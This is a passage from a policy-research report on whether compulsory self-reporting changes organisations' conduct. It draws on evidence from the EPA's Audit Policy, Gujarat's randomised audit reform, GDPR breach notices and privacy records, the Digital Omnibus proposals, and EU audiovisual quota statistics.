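The companies in Grewal's study had volunteered figures on their emissions. Companies in the United States can also volunteer that they have broken environmental law. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find a violation themselves, promptly disclose it and correct it. The policy closely resembles Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a regulator offers lower penalties to those who confess, although disclosure is neither periodic nor required.

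Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, much as the model predicts. In a 2008 version of the study, however, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases only among facilities with clean compliance records, and no such evidence among those with worse records. A regulator that inspects every self-disclosing company less often would then also be inspecting less often some facilities that may not have improved.

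Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. It was more likely to be a reporting violation, and less likely to involve emissions, than those the EPA found.

Both findings could be true if the companies that voluntarily report their own violations are mostly well-run ones with little to hide. Reporting would then be a sign of good management, not a cause of it. That makes the American evidence useful to a regulator deciding which companies to inspect, but weak support for the idea that compulsory reports would improve companies that would never have reported voluntarily.

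### A duty with few checks, and a trial that added them

Not every mandatory report has an effect. Since 2017, an EU directive on non-financial reporting (2014/95/EU) has required large companies to report on environmental matters, treatment of employees, human rights and bribery. Charl de Villiers and other researchers compared companies' social and environmental performance from 2009 to 2020, before and after the directive took effect. According to the University of Auckland's *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024), they found no meaningful improvement among European companies, either over time or compared with American ones.

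De Villiers suggests that the directive may have failed partly because it gave companies little detailed guidance, did not require audits and imposed weak penalties. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the directive had all three weaknesses at once. The directive may also have failed because many companies were already publishing such information; Grewal cites an estimate of 67% of those affected. The British volunteers responded to a similar duty, but they could compare their tonnes of carbon dioxide with their rivals', and a company can't easily make such a comparison with an account of its human rights policy. The study found no meaningful improvement across many topics and countries, but there may still have been small effects, or larger ones on particular topics.

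An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence on audits. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. An outside auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution during three visits a year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, which gave it almost as much influence over the audit as over a report of its own.

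The regulator had the power to strike off dishonest auditors. If a factory failed to submit an audit, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity. Yet about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted nothing in a typical year, and the regulator hardly used the audits it received because it considered them unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

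Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly chose about half of the 473 factories subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

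The other factories kept the old system, and their audit reports turned out to be largely fictitious. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, but the independent engineers measured the same factories and found 59% above it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of the readings fell just below the limit, apparently because auditors preferred figures that were legal but not unusually good.

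The new system made the reports far more accurate. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangements overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by 29 percentage points. The reform reduced that overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at factories in the reformed group than at their other factories. Changing who hired and paid the auditors, and whether anyone checked their work, was therefore enough to improve the reports without finding more honest auditors.

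The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured both groups of factories and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to believe that the extreme readings were genuine.

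The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. When the regulator found a factory polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% above ten times the limit. Moderately dirty factories therefore had little to fear from an honest report and went on polluting as before. The deterrence model predicts this when admitting a violation costs less than fixing it.

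Because Duflo and colleagues assigned the factories by lottery, their study avoids most of the doubts about selection that affect the others. But they introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise the bonus separately. The trial ended after two years, and over a longer period factories might have learned to bribe the engineers who did the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

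Both groups of factories had the same duty throughout, so the trial measures what verification adds to a reporting duty. The comparison group shows that an audit requirement may reveal little when the company chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

### Which conditions the results support

The table compares the mandatory regimes on four of the five conditions drawn from the theories. It omits the fifth, repetition, because all of these regimes required repeated reports.

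| Regime | Target | Verification | Reader who could act | Consequences for a bad report | Change in conduct or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention (Creamer and Simmons) | Broad, but recommendations grow more specific | Experts' questions and shadow reports | Legislators, voters, press | Public criticism | Rights score 0.235 higher per additional review |
| US mines (Christensen and colleagues) | Citations | Government inspectors write the record | Investors, top managers | Executives certify the financial report | Serious injuries down 13% |
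| UK carbon reports (Grewal) | Tonnes of emissions | Auditor reviews the directors' report | Investors, rivals | Criminal offence to report falsely | Emissions down 11.8% |
| EU non-financial reports (University of Auckland) | Many topics, little guidance | No audit requirement | Investors, the public | Weak penalties | No meaningful improvement |
| Gujarat's new audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Pollution readings | Independent re-checks of 20% of readings | Regulator with power to close plants | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors | Pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |

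The evidence is strongest for verification, because only the Gujarat study assigned a condition at random. That trial also supports the need for a reader who can act on the reports, because the factories that cleaned up were the ones that faced serious penalties. The mine study supports this too, though the readers there were investors rather than a regulator.

The case for measurable targets is weaker. The regimes with clear numbers did better than the EU directive, but they also differed from it in other ways, and the torture convention had some effect with a rather vague target. Only Creamer and Simmons compared different amounts of repetition. None of the studies varied the penalty for an empty report, so the advice to reject such reports is supported only by theory.

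Outsiders can check reports from mines and factories more easily than reports from technology companies. An engineer with the right instrument can measure the pollution in a factory's wastewater, and a miner's injury leaves a record outside the company. But platforms and AI developers hold most of the information about their own moderation and internal use of models, respectively. If Plaza, the invented platform, misstates its removal time, outsiders can't repeat the measurement unless the law or the company gives them the data. The effect of the Gujarat reform depended on such repeat measurements.

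The response among British companies also depended on figures that rivals could compare. Platforms that define removal time differently can't compare their results, which is a reason to expect common reporting templates to have more effect than the early, inconsistent reports. Because California's risk summaries are confidential, rivals can't compare them and investors can't be alarmed by them. The summaries could still influence a developer if its own managers act on them, or if a state official reads one and asks about it when the next is submitted.

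The Gujarat findings are also a reason for concern about the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms pay for their own independent audits, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Large audit firms with reputations to protect may behave better than small ones competing on price, but Duflo and colleagues concluded from recent American experience that reputation is not enough without oversight, even when a few firms dominate the market.

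## Data protection: breach notices, internal records and interviews with privacy staff

The GDPR requires few periodic reports, so evidence about it cannot show what a fixed schedule adds. But that evidence is relevant to whether organisations behave differently when they have to document their own conduct.

### Who reads the paperwork

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive imposed a broader filing duty, requiring organisations to notify the national authority of their data processing in general. Helbing, in *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, explains that the GDPR replaced this with an internal record because the old duty had a reputation for being bureaucratic and doing little for data protection. That was a political judgement based on two decades of filings, not a measurement of the duty's effect.

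Failing to keep this record can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a missing record does not make the processing itself unlawful. The GDPR as adopted exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff, but not for processing that is more than occasional, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30*. The exemption therefore does not cover a small firm's monthly payroll.

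Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale monitoring of a public place. The organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, assesses the risks and lists its safeguards. It has to consult the authority only if the risk would remain high despite those safeguards, and it does not have to publish the assessment.

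| Document | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of processing (Article 30) | Kept continuously | The authority, on request |
| Breach notice (Article 33) | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The authority |
| Log of all breaches (Article 33) | After every breach, reported or not | The authority, if it checks |
| Message to the people affected (Article 34) | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | Those people |
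| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Before high-risk processing starts | The authority, if high risk remains or if it asks |

Only the breach notice and the message to affected people routinely reach readers outside the organisation. They are also the easiest to study, because breaches can lead to crimes that other organisations count.

### Breach laws and identity theft

American states provide a better test of breach notices than Europe does. The GDPR took effect throughout the EU on one day, which left no member state for comparison. In the United States, California's breach law took effect in 2003 and other states followed at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

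Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. A much larger effect on identity theft as a whole was unlikely, because corporate breaches caused at most 35% of the known cases. Other causes included stolen wallets and post.

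The estimate is not very stable. In a 2008 workshop version, Romanosky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, and a trade newspaper reported that breach laws do not reduce identity theft. *Please read more carefully*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, objected that the data might be too poor to reveal an effect. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* gave the early estimate as a 2% reduction for 2002 to 2007. The published figure is three times as large and uses two more years of data, during which more states adopted laws.

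The estimate may understate the true effect for two reasons. A letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts, discover a theft they would have missed and complain to the FTC. A company that tightens its security because of California's law may also protect its customers in Nevada, which reduces the difference between the states. The British carbon reports raised the same problem.

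Identity theft can also fall without companies improving their security, because people who receive a breach letter can freeze their credit or cancel a card. Romanosky and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the reporting duty either improving companies' security or failing to improve it.

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* found that requiring companies to notify state regulators of breaches cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while a basic duty to tell consumers had little effect. Laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches raised reports of identity theft by about 4%. Kesari used FTC data since 2000 and synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier rates of identity theft followed a similar path.

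The 10% reduction fits the idea that a report works better when its reader can act on it. A state attorney general who receives a notice can investigate the company, while a customer can usually do little more than watch a bank account. The 4% rise is harder to interpret. People who receive many trivial warnings may start ignoring serious ones, or the extra letters may lead more victims to report.

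### Do breach laws make companies more secure?

In theory, a breach disclosure law makes companies spend more on security, because customers who learn of a breach may take their business elsewhere. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a 2024 paper on these laws, identifies this threat to reputation and demand as the main way they are supposed to work, but says that whether they do is "far from settled".

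Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so researchers have looked for visible signs of spending. Raviv Murciano-Goroff, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019), examined the age of the software on American organisations' web servers, because old versions often contain known weaknesses. The laws had only a modest effect on how up to date the software was. This is direct evidence of what organisations did, but it covers only a small and public part of their security. A company might protect its customer database much better without updating its web server.

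Companies may also spend more on the wrong protection. Many state laws do not require a notice if the lost data was encrypted, which gives companies a reason to buy encryption software. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no evidence that American hospitals using such software had fewer publicised data losses. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, and hospitals may have become less careful with laptops they believed to be safe. Miller and Tucker studied encryption, not the breach laws themselves, but their result suggests that a purchase the law rewards may not reduce harm.

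### What the number of notices reveals

The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys European data protection authorities every year, counted more than 59,000 breach notices in the first eight months after the GDPR took effect in 2018, or about 240 a day. In the year to January 2026 the average was 443 a day, 22% more than a year earlier. More attacks, better detection and greater awareness of the duty could each explain the increase.

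Differences in security cannot explain why the number of notices varies so much between countries. In those first eight months, Dutch organisations filed about 15,400 notices and Italian ones 610, making the Dutch rate per head of population around 90 times the Italian rate. The Netherlands had introduced a breach notice duty in 2016, so Dutch organisations already had two years of practice. Either Italian organisations failed to report a great many breaches, or Dutch ones reported many that did not matter, or both.

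There is good evidence of over-reporting. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) received about 14,000 breach notices in the GDPR's first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. It reported in *GDPR: One year on* (2019) that about 82% of the cases it had closed required no action from the organisation. In 2018, a deputy commissioner had complained that about a third of the organisations that called the ICO's breach helpline decided, after talking to staff, that they did not need to report. However, a notice that required no action was not necessarily pointless, since some organisations had presumably fixed the problem before the ICO looked at the case.

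Under-reporting is much harder to measure, though late reports provide a few clues. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a theft of customer data 22 days late, and the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately. But both companies did report. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a fine for lateness raises the cost of confessing, so a company that has missed the deadline and thinks discovery is unlikely may say nothing.

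### Longer policies and slightly less tracking

Organisations also describe their own conduct in privacy policies, and the GDPR expanded what these must contain. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019) monitored 6,579 popular websites in all 28 countries then in the EU. By 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, 84.5% of the sites had a privacy policy. Of those that already had one, 72.6% updated it close to that date. The share showing a cookie notice reached 62.1%, up 16 percentage points since January.

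*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the GDPR. The later versions covered more data practices and met more of the law's requirements, but they were considerably longer, and some covered additional topics only in vaguer language.

A website can change its privacy policy without changing the code that tracks visitors. Anyone can observe much of that tracking by loading a page and recording which other companies' servers it contacts and which cookies it stores. Web tracking is therefore one of the few areas of technology regulation where outsiders can repeat the measurements.

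*Changes in Third-Party Content on European News Websites after GDPR* (Libert, Graves and Nielsen, 2018) found that news sites in seven countries set 22% fewer third-party cookies without consent in July 2018 than in April, but it had no comparison group. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics providers, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, though websites still used fewer advertising companies, the category regulators had scrutinised most.

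Another comparison suggests a more durable effect. Lukic, Miller and Skiera, in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, studied 294 publishers from 2017 to 2019 and estimated that the law reduced the number of trackers per publisher by about 15%. Tracking increased less among publishers subject to the law than in the comparison group, but it still increased, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the GDPR look like a failure.

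So practice did change somewhat, but much less than the documents did. Even this change does not show that documentation itself works, because the GDPR also set stricter standards for consent and allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The effect persisted in advertising, which suggests that websites were responding to the threat of enforcement.

Some websites' consent records were false. Many sites use a standard system that stores each visitor's choice about tracking and passes it to advertisers. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?*, tested 560 of these sites in detail and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. They also found 27 sites that recorded consent from visitors who had explicitly refused it, which an authority inspecting only the consent records would not have detected.

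### Two accounts of privacy work

Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its internal records and impact assessments, so researchers have interviewed the people who write them. The two best-known accounts from this research seem to contradict each other.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers had direct access to senior executives and took part in decisions about new products. They saw their job as meeting customers' expectations, not just obeying specific rules. They attributed much of their influence to two outside pressures. The first was that the FTC could pursue any practice it considered unfair or deceptive, so a company could not be certain that following a checklist would protect it. The second was that state breach laws put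 other companies' failures in the news, which helped privacy officers persuade their own executives to take privacy seriously.

For the book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to Germany, Spain, France and the UK. They found influential privacy officers in Germany as well as the United States. Privacy staff in France and Spain tended to have less standing and to concentrate on legal formalities, including registering databases with the authority, a requirement the GDPR later abolished. The pattern suggests that a heavy filing duty can turn privacy into clerical work, although the five countries differ in many other ways.

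For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed people further down the organisation, including engineers, designers and other technologists, as well as lawyers who draft privacy notices. Waldman found that privacy barely figured in product design. Many technologists equated it with giving users a notice or keeping hackers out, and some had little contact with their company's privacy office.

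Waldman examined the companies that sell compliance software in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Their products can generate records of processing and impact assessments from questionnaires and templates. The vendor's engineers therefore decide much of what the law means in practice, and the customer gets a completed form to show an authority. Waldman saw this as an example of the symbolic compliance that Edelman had found among employers.

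The two accounts can both be true. Suppose Plaza, the invented platform, has a respected privacy officer who persuades the board to adopt a policy of deleting location data after 30 days. The engineers who maintain the advertising system have never read the policy, and their database still contains five years of locations. The privacy officer would truthfully report having influence, and the engineers would truthfully say that privacy plays no part in their work.

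Bamberger and Mulligan also deliberately studied leading companies, and they did so before the GDPR. The GDPR then required the same documents from hundreds of thousands of organisations that had no privacy leader and did not want to hire one. For them, a software subscription is the cheapest way to comply. A duty that strengthens an existing privacy department may therefore produce little more than forms in organisations without one.

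The interviewees were not a random sample, so neither account can show how common each situation is. Interviews reveal who attends which meeting and who can delay a product, but they are also weak evidence of what companies do in practice, because even a privacy officer with a veto may not know what is in the advertising database.

### The proposals to cut notices and records

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax several of these duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority of a breach, would use a common EU template, and would have to report only more serious breaches.

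The higher threshold matters more than the deadline. Organisations must currently notify the authority of a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk", whereas under the proposal they would do so only if it is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). A company that cannot tell how serious a breach is must therefore report it under the current rule, but could choose not to under the proposed one.

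The extra day would matter less. Hickman, a lawyer at White & Case (2026), welcomed it but expected it to make "very little difference" to most companies, because the first notice has to be brief and the details follow later. The member states seem to have agreed that it could be dropped, since a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the higher threshold but returned to 72 hours. The draft would also require organisations to keep documenting every breach, including those they no longer had to report. It would replace the national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a single EU list, and add a common template for the assessments.

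The position that the member states agreed in October 2026 would give each country its own entry point for incident reports instead of the single EU portal that the Commission proposed (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. It was expected to do so in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split within the largest political group. The current threshold and deadline remain in force until Parliament and the member states agree.

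In May 2025, the Commission separately proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 staff from keeping records of processing, unless the processing is likely to put people at high risk.

Supporters of the Digital Omnibus emphasise costs, and expect the whole package to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that read breach notices, and the European Data Protection Supervisor also backed the proposal's higher notification threshold and longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026. The ICO's experience helps to explain this support, since an authority that spends its time closing trivial cases has less time for serious ones.

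Opponents object mainly to other parts of the package, such as easier use of personal data to train AI. A coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, unions and researchers argued in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) that the changes would weaken fundamental rights and increase legal uncertainty. For breach notices, the strongest reason for concern is that each company would judge how serious its own breach was, and the authority would not see the breaches that the company judged minor.

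Suppose an authority receives 400 notices a month, 100 of them about high-risk breaches, and companies mistakenly rate 20 of those 100 as less serious. The authority still receives those 20 under the current rule, and a careful official can find them. Under the proposal, it would receive only the 80 that companies rate as high-risk. It would lose a valuable chance to catch the other 20 if it has the staff to read all 400 notices properly, but an authority that only skims them may lose little and handle the 80 better.

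Kesari's results support both sides. The finding on low-risk breaches favours a higher threshold, but it concerns American laws whose notices go mainly to consumers. The GDPR already requires companies to tell the people affected only when the risk is high. The proposal would instead reduce notices to regulators, the kind that seemed to reduce identity theft. Authorities could limit the loss by inspecting a random sample of companies' breach logs, much like the re-checks in Gujarat.

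### How far each kind of evidence reaches

The higher threshold would also reduce the number of notices even if security did not improve, so later figures in the longest data series on the GDPR could not be compared directly with earlier ones. That series is evidence only about filing. The other kinds of evidence cover more than filing, but each has a weakness.

| Evidence | Level of change it can detect | Main reason for doubt |
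|---|---|---|
| Number of breach notices | Reports filed | Countries differ in reporting habits |
| Text of privacy policies | Documents published | A site can rewrite its policy and keep its trackers |
| Interviews with privacy staff and engineers | Internal procedures | Researchers chose whom to interview |
| Cookies, trackers and server software | Practice | Consent rules and fines changed too |
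| Identity theft complaints | Harm | Victims may have protected themselves |

None of these studies followed the same organisations from one level to the next. Researchers can count the trackers on a company's website but do not know whether its privacy officer had any say in removing them. They also cannot tell whether companies that bought compliance software lost less data than companies that did not.

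## Audiovisual media: trends in the official statistics

Unlike the GDPR, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive has a fixed reporting schedule and official figures that go back decades. These figures measure practice, namely how much European content television channels and streaming services offer. But the channels and services supply the figures themselves, and most of the figures cover something that is also subject to a legal quota.

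### How the figures reach the Commission

A television channel's qualifying time excludes news, sport, games, advertising, teletext and teleshopping. If a channel broadcasts 24 hours a day and 8 of those hours are excluded content, more than 8 of the remaining 16 hours should be European. Streaming services count titles rather than hours. Under the Commission's guidelines, a film counts as one title, and so does a whole season of a series.

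The services send their figures to the national regulator, in most countries once a year. Hungary requires data from broadcasters every month, while Denmark and Finland require it only every two years. The government then reports to the Commission, which publishes EU averages together with the results of an independent study. The European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010), as amended in 2018, sets these duties for governments:

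| Subject | Article | What governments must ensure | Report to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| European works on demand | 13 | At least 30% of each catalogue, displayed prominently | Every two years, from December 2021 |
| European works on television | 16 and 17 | A majority of qualifying time, and 10% of time or budget for independent producers | Every two years, from October 1991 |
| Access for people with disabilities | 7 | Services become "progressively more accessible" | Every three years, from December 2022 |
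| Media literacy | 33a | Measures to develop the public's skills | Every three years, from December 2022 |

The television quota applies only "where practicable". A country that cannot reach a majority need only stay above its average for 1988, or for 1990 in Greece and Portugal.

### The reported trend

The table shows the average share of European works according to governments' reports. The figures up to 2014 come from the European Commission's *Reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2020). The later ones come from the Commission's 2023 report of the same title and its *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024).

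| Year | Television (share of qualifying time) | On demand (share of titles) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 63.8% | – |
| 2011 | 64.1% | – |
| 2013 | 64.3% | – |
| 2014 | 63.7% | – |
| 2015 | 70.3% | 45% |
| 2016 | 70.5% | 63% |
| 2017 | 71.4% | 42% |
| 2018 | 70.9% | – |
| 2019 | 72.6% | 54% |
| 2020 | 68% | 63% |
| 2021 | 69% | 64% |

The television figures show one large rise, between 2014 and 2015, but Brexit may account for much of it. The figures up to 2014 include the United Kingdom, which had 142 of the 1,102 channels counted and an average share of only 37.3%. The 2015 to 2019 figures exclude the UK because governments submitted them after it had left the EU. If each channel counts equally, removing the British channels raises the 2014 average from 63.7% to about 67.6%.

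The on-demand average is even less stable. It fell from 63% to 42% in a single year, probably more because governments included different services than because the catalogues changed. Some governments supplied data for only some of the years. The television data has similar gaps. The Netherlands, for example, supplied figures for 87 broadcasters in 2020 and 7 in 2021, because its commercial broadcasters report only every second year.

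The statistics omit many services. In 2021, six governments reported no on-demand shares, and the rest covered only some of their services. The 64% average is therefore based on 533 of the 1,444 non-exempt services (37%). Coverage was higher for television, at 57%. Even filing the report, the lowest of the four levels of change, was incomplete thirty years after the first television reports were due.

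Some of the figures that governments did report were clearly wrong. Governments also reported the share of revenue that on-demand services spent on European works. The averages for 2015 to 2019 ranged from 0.99% in French-speaking Belgium to 82% in Denmark. For several services the figure was 100%, which the European Commission called "not credible".

### What an independent count found

Researchers working for the European Commission made their own count, using catalogue data from the streaming guide JustWatch and electronic programme guides for television. The Commission's *On the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17 of Directive 2010/13/EU* (2024) compares their results with the governments' figures.

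| Requirement | Governments' reports for 2021 | Independent count, winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% European works on demand | 64% | 35% |
| Majority of European works on television | 69% | 38% |
| 10% independent European works on television | 41.4% | Less than 3% |

On-demand services meet their quota on average in both the governments' and the researchers' figures. Television channels comfortably meet both of their quotas in the governments' figures but miss both in the researchers' figures.

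The different dates, one of several partial explanations the Commission suggests, account for little of the on-demand gap. The previous study examined catalogues in May 2021, within the period the governments were reporting on, and found a European share of only 36%.

The choice of services probably matters more. The European Commission notes that governments' data tended to cover only smaller local services. Small catalogues can also dominate an average. Suppose five local services have 200 titles each, 95% of them European, and five international services have 4,000 titles each, 30% of them European. The average European share across the ten services is 62.5%, but only 33% of all the titles are European. A government and a researcher could therefore report very different figures even if both counted correctly.

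The independent count for television also has a serious weakness, because the researchers could determine the country of origin for only about 30% to 50% of the works. If they knew the origin of half the programmes, and 38% of those were European, the true European share could in principle be anywhere from 19% to 69%, depending on the other half. The count is a good reason to doubt the governments' figures but cannot replace them. The result for independent producers is also uncertain, because countries define independence differently.

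The quotas apply to each service, and averages also hide the differences between services. In the researchers' data, only about 12% of the titles on Disney+ in Italy and Ireland were European. On Amazon Prime Video, the share was over 53% in Italy and 28% in Ireland. On television, 263 of roughly 900 channels gave more than half of their qualifying time to European works, and 131 gave less than 11%. Even governments' own reports for 2015 to 2019 showed that 40% of channels in Czechia and 38% in Lithuania missed the quota, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission report on the promotion of European works*.

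### Separating the report from the quota

Even perfect figures would not show the effect of the reporting duty separately from that of the quota. Television has had both for the whole period, so there is no earlier period with only the quota for comparison. For streaming, the 2018 amendment introduced the quota and more frequent reports at the same time.

The timing also does not suggest that the rules raised the on-demand share. The reported share rose from 54% in 2019 to 63% in 2020, but it had already been 63% in 2016, before the amendment. The new quota was in force in only 17 countries during 2020 and 2021, and many services did not have to comply until later. The independent count barely changed, from 36% in 2021 to 35% in 2023, although the second sample included more services.

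Other factors were affecting catalogues. Some countries require streaming services to pay for European productions, and in France subscription services must spend 20% to 25% of their French turnover on them. Competition for subscribers may have affected catalogues too. Spending on original European content grew by 80% over the past decade, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Original European content spending reaches EUR 24.7 billion in 2025* (2026).

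Under the Commission's guidelines, a channel with an audience share below 0.3% can ask its regulator for an exemption from the reporting duty, but it must still meet the quota. Researchers could use programme guides to compare channels just below this threshold with channels just above it, which would come close to isolating the effect of reporting. The comparison would be imperfect because a channel that expects to miss the quota has more reason to ask for the exemption.

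The evidence on governments' procedures is better. From 2011 to 2014, nine countries had no system for monitoring on-demand services, and three of them collected information from services only when a report to the Commission was due. The duty to report clearly caused the data collection in those three countries, but it apparently had no other effect. By 2020–21, only four EU countries lacked a monitoring system, though the new quota had given regulators another reason to monitor.

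The television quota stayed the same, so it cannot explain a similar change there. The European Commission had repeatedly asked governments to verify broadcasters' figures. Sixteen countries had a way of doing so by 2013–14, and nearly all countries did by 2020–21. Cyprus, for instance, checked randomly selected two-week samples. But 17 of the 27 countries assigned no staff specifically to verification, and the other ten each assigned between one and ten employees. Given the gap between the official and independent figures, many of these checks may have been superficial.

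Services also risked little by reporting a low share of European works. Governments reported no fines under the on-demand article for 2011 to 2014, when the directive did not yet set a minimum share. In 2020–21 the maximum fine for an on-demand service was €10,000 in Slovakia and €34,940 in Malta, and Bulgaria had no penalty. A large streaming company could more easily pay such a fine than change its catalogue.

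Governments faced even less pressure. Under the torture convention, experts question a government's representatives in person, but the European Commission only "encourages" governments to provide complete data and explain their methods. Its comments also arrive years after the period they cover, too late to be of much use to a regulator in correcting a broadcaster's schedule. The Commission published its report on 2011 to 2014 in October 2020 and its report on 2020 and 2021 in June 2024. In April 2026, the latter was still the newest report on European works listed on the Commission's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* page.

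### Duties with and without a number

The directive also contains duties with no numerical target, which can be compared with those that have one to see what difference a target makes. The closest comparison is within Article 13, which requires streaming services to fill 30% of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence, but sets no threshold for prominence. Both rules apply to the same services, and governments report on both at the same intervals.

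Governments' reports on prominence mostly list the tools that services use, such as banners, a section for European works or a search filter. Seventeen countries supplied such data for 2020–21, but few covered all their services, and the European Commission concluded that a robust analysis was not possible.

Researchers could still check prominence by visiting the services, and did so for the most popular subscription services in 15 countries. On average, 40% had a homepage section for European or national works. Netflix usually had one. Mubi never did, although it had the highest European share of any multi-country service in the catalogue study, at 64% in Italy. A service that offers mostly European films has little need for a separate section, so counting these sections is a poor way to measure how easily viewers find European works.

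The duty on accessibility is even vaguer. A broadcaster that subtitles 40% of its programmes becomes progressively more accessible whether it raises that share to 41% or to 90%. The directive requires services to report regularly to their regulator on what they have done, but it does not prescribe a common measure, such as hours with subtitles, sign language or audio description.

The Commission's January 2024 report on the directive as a whole concluded that on-demand services had become more accessible, according to Cineuropa's *La Commission européenne qualifie la directive sur les services de médias audiovisuels*. About half of the member states had set specific accessibility requirements for these services, and several had drawn up action plans. These changes in rules and procedures do not establish how much more a deaf or blind viewer can follow.

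Governments must report every three years on their media literacy measures, which could be anything from a school programme to a website. These reports can list measures without showing whether people have become better at judging what they see. The European Commission lists no separate report on media literacy or accessibility, and without a common indicator there is no EU-wide trend comparable to the one for European works.

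This contrast gives limited support to numerical targets. Because the quota is numerical, outsiders could count European works and challenge the official figures. But the contrast does not prove that numerical targets change behaviour more, since the independent count found no clear rise in European works offered by on-demand services. The quota also benefits an organised industry, which may explain part of the difference in attention.

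Video-sharing platforms, which the directive has covered since 2018, also have duties with no numerical target. For example, they must take appropriate measures to protect children. Cineuropa reported that relatively few governments could tell the Commission how platforms were applying these measures.

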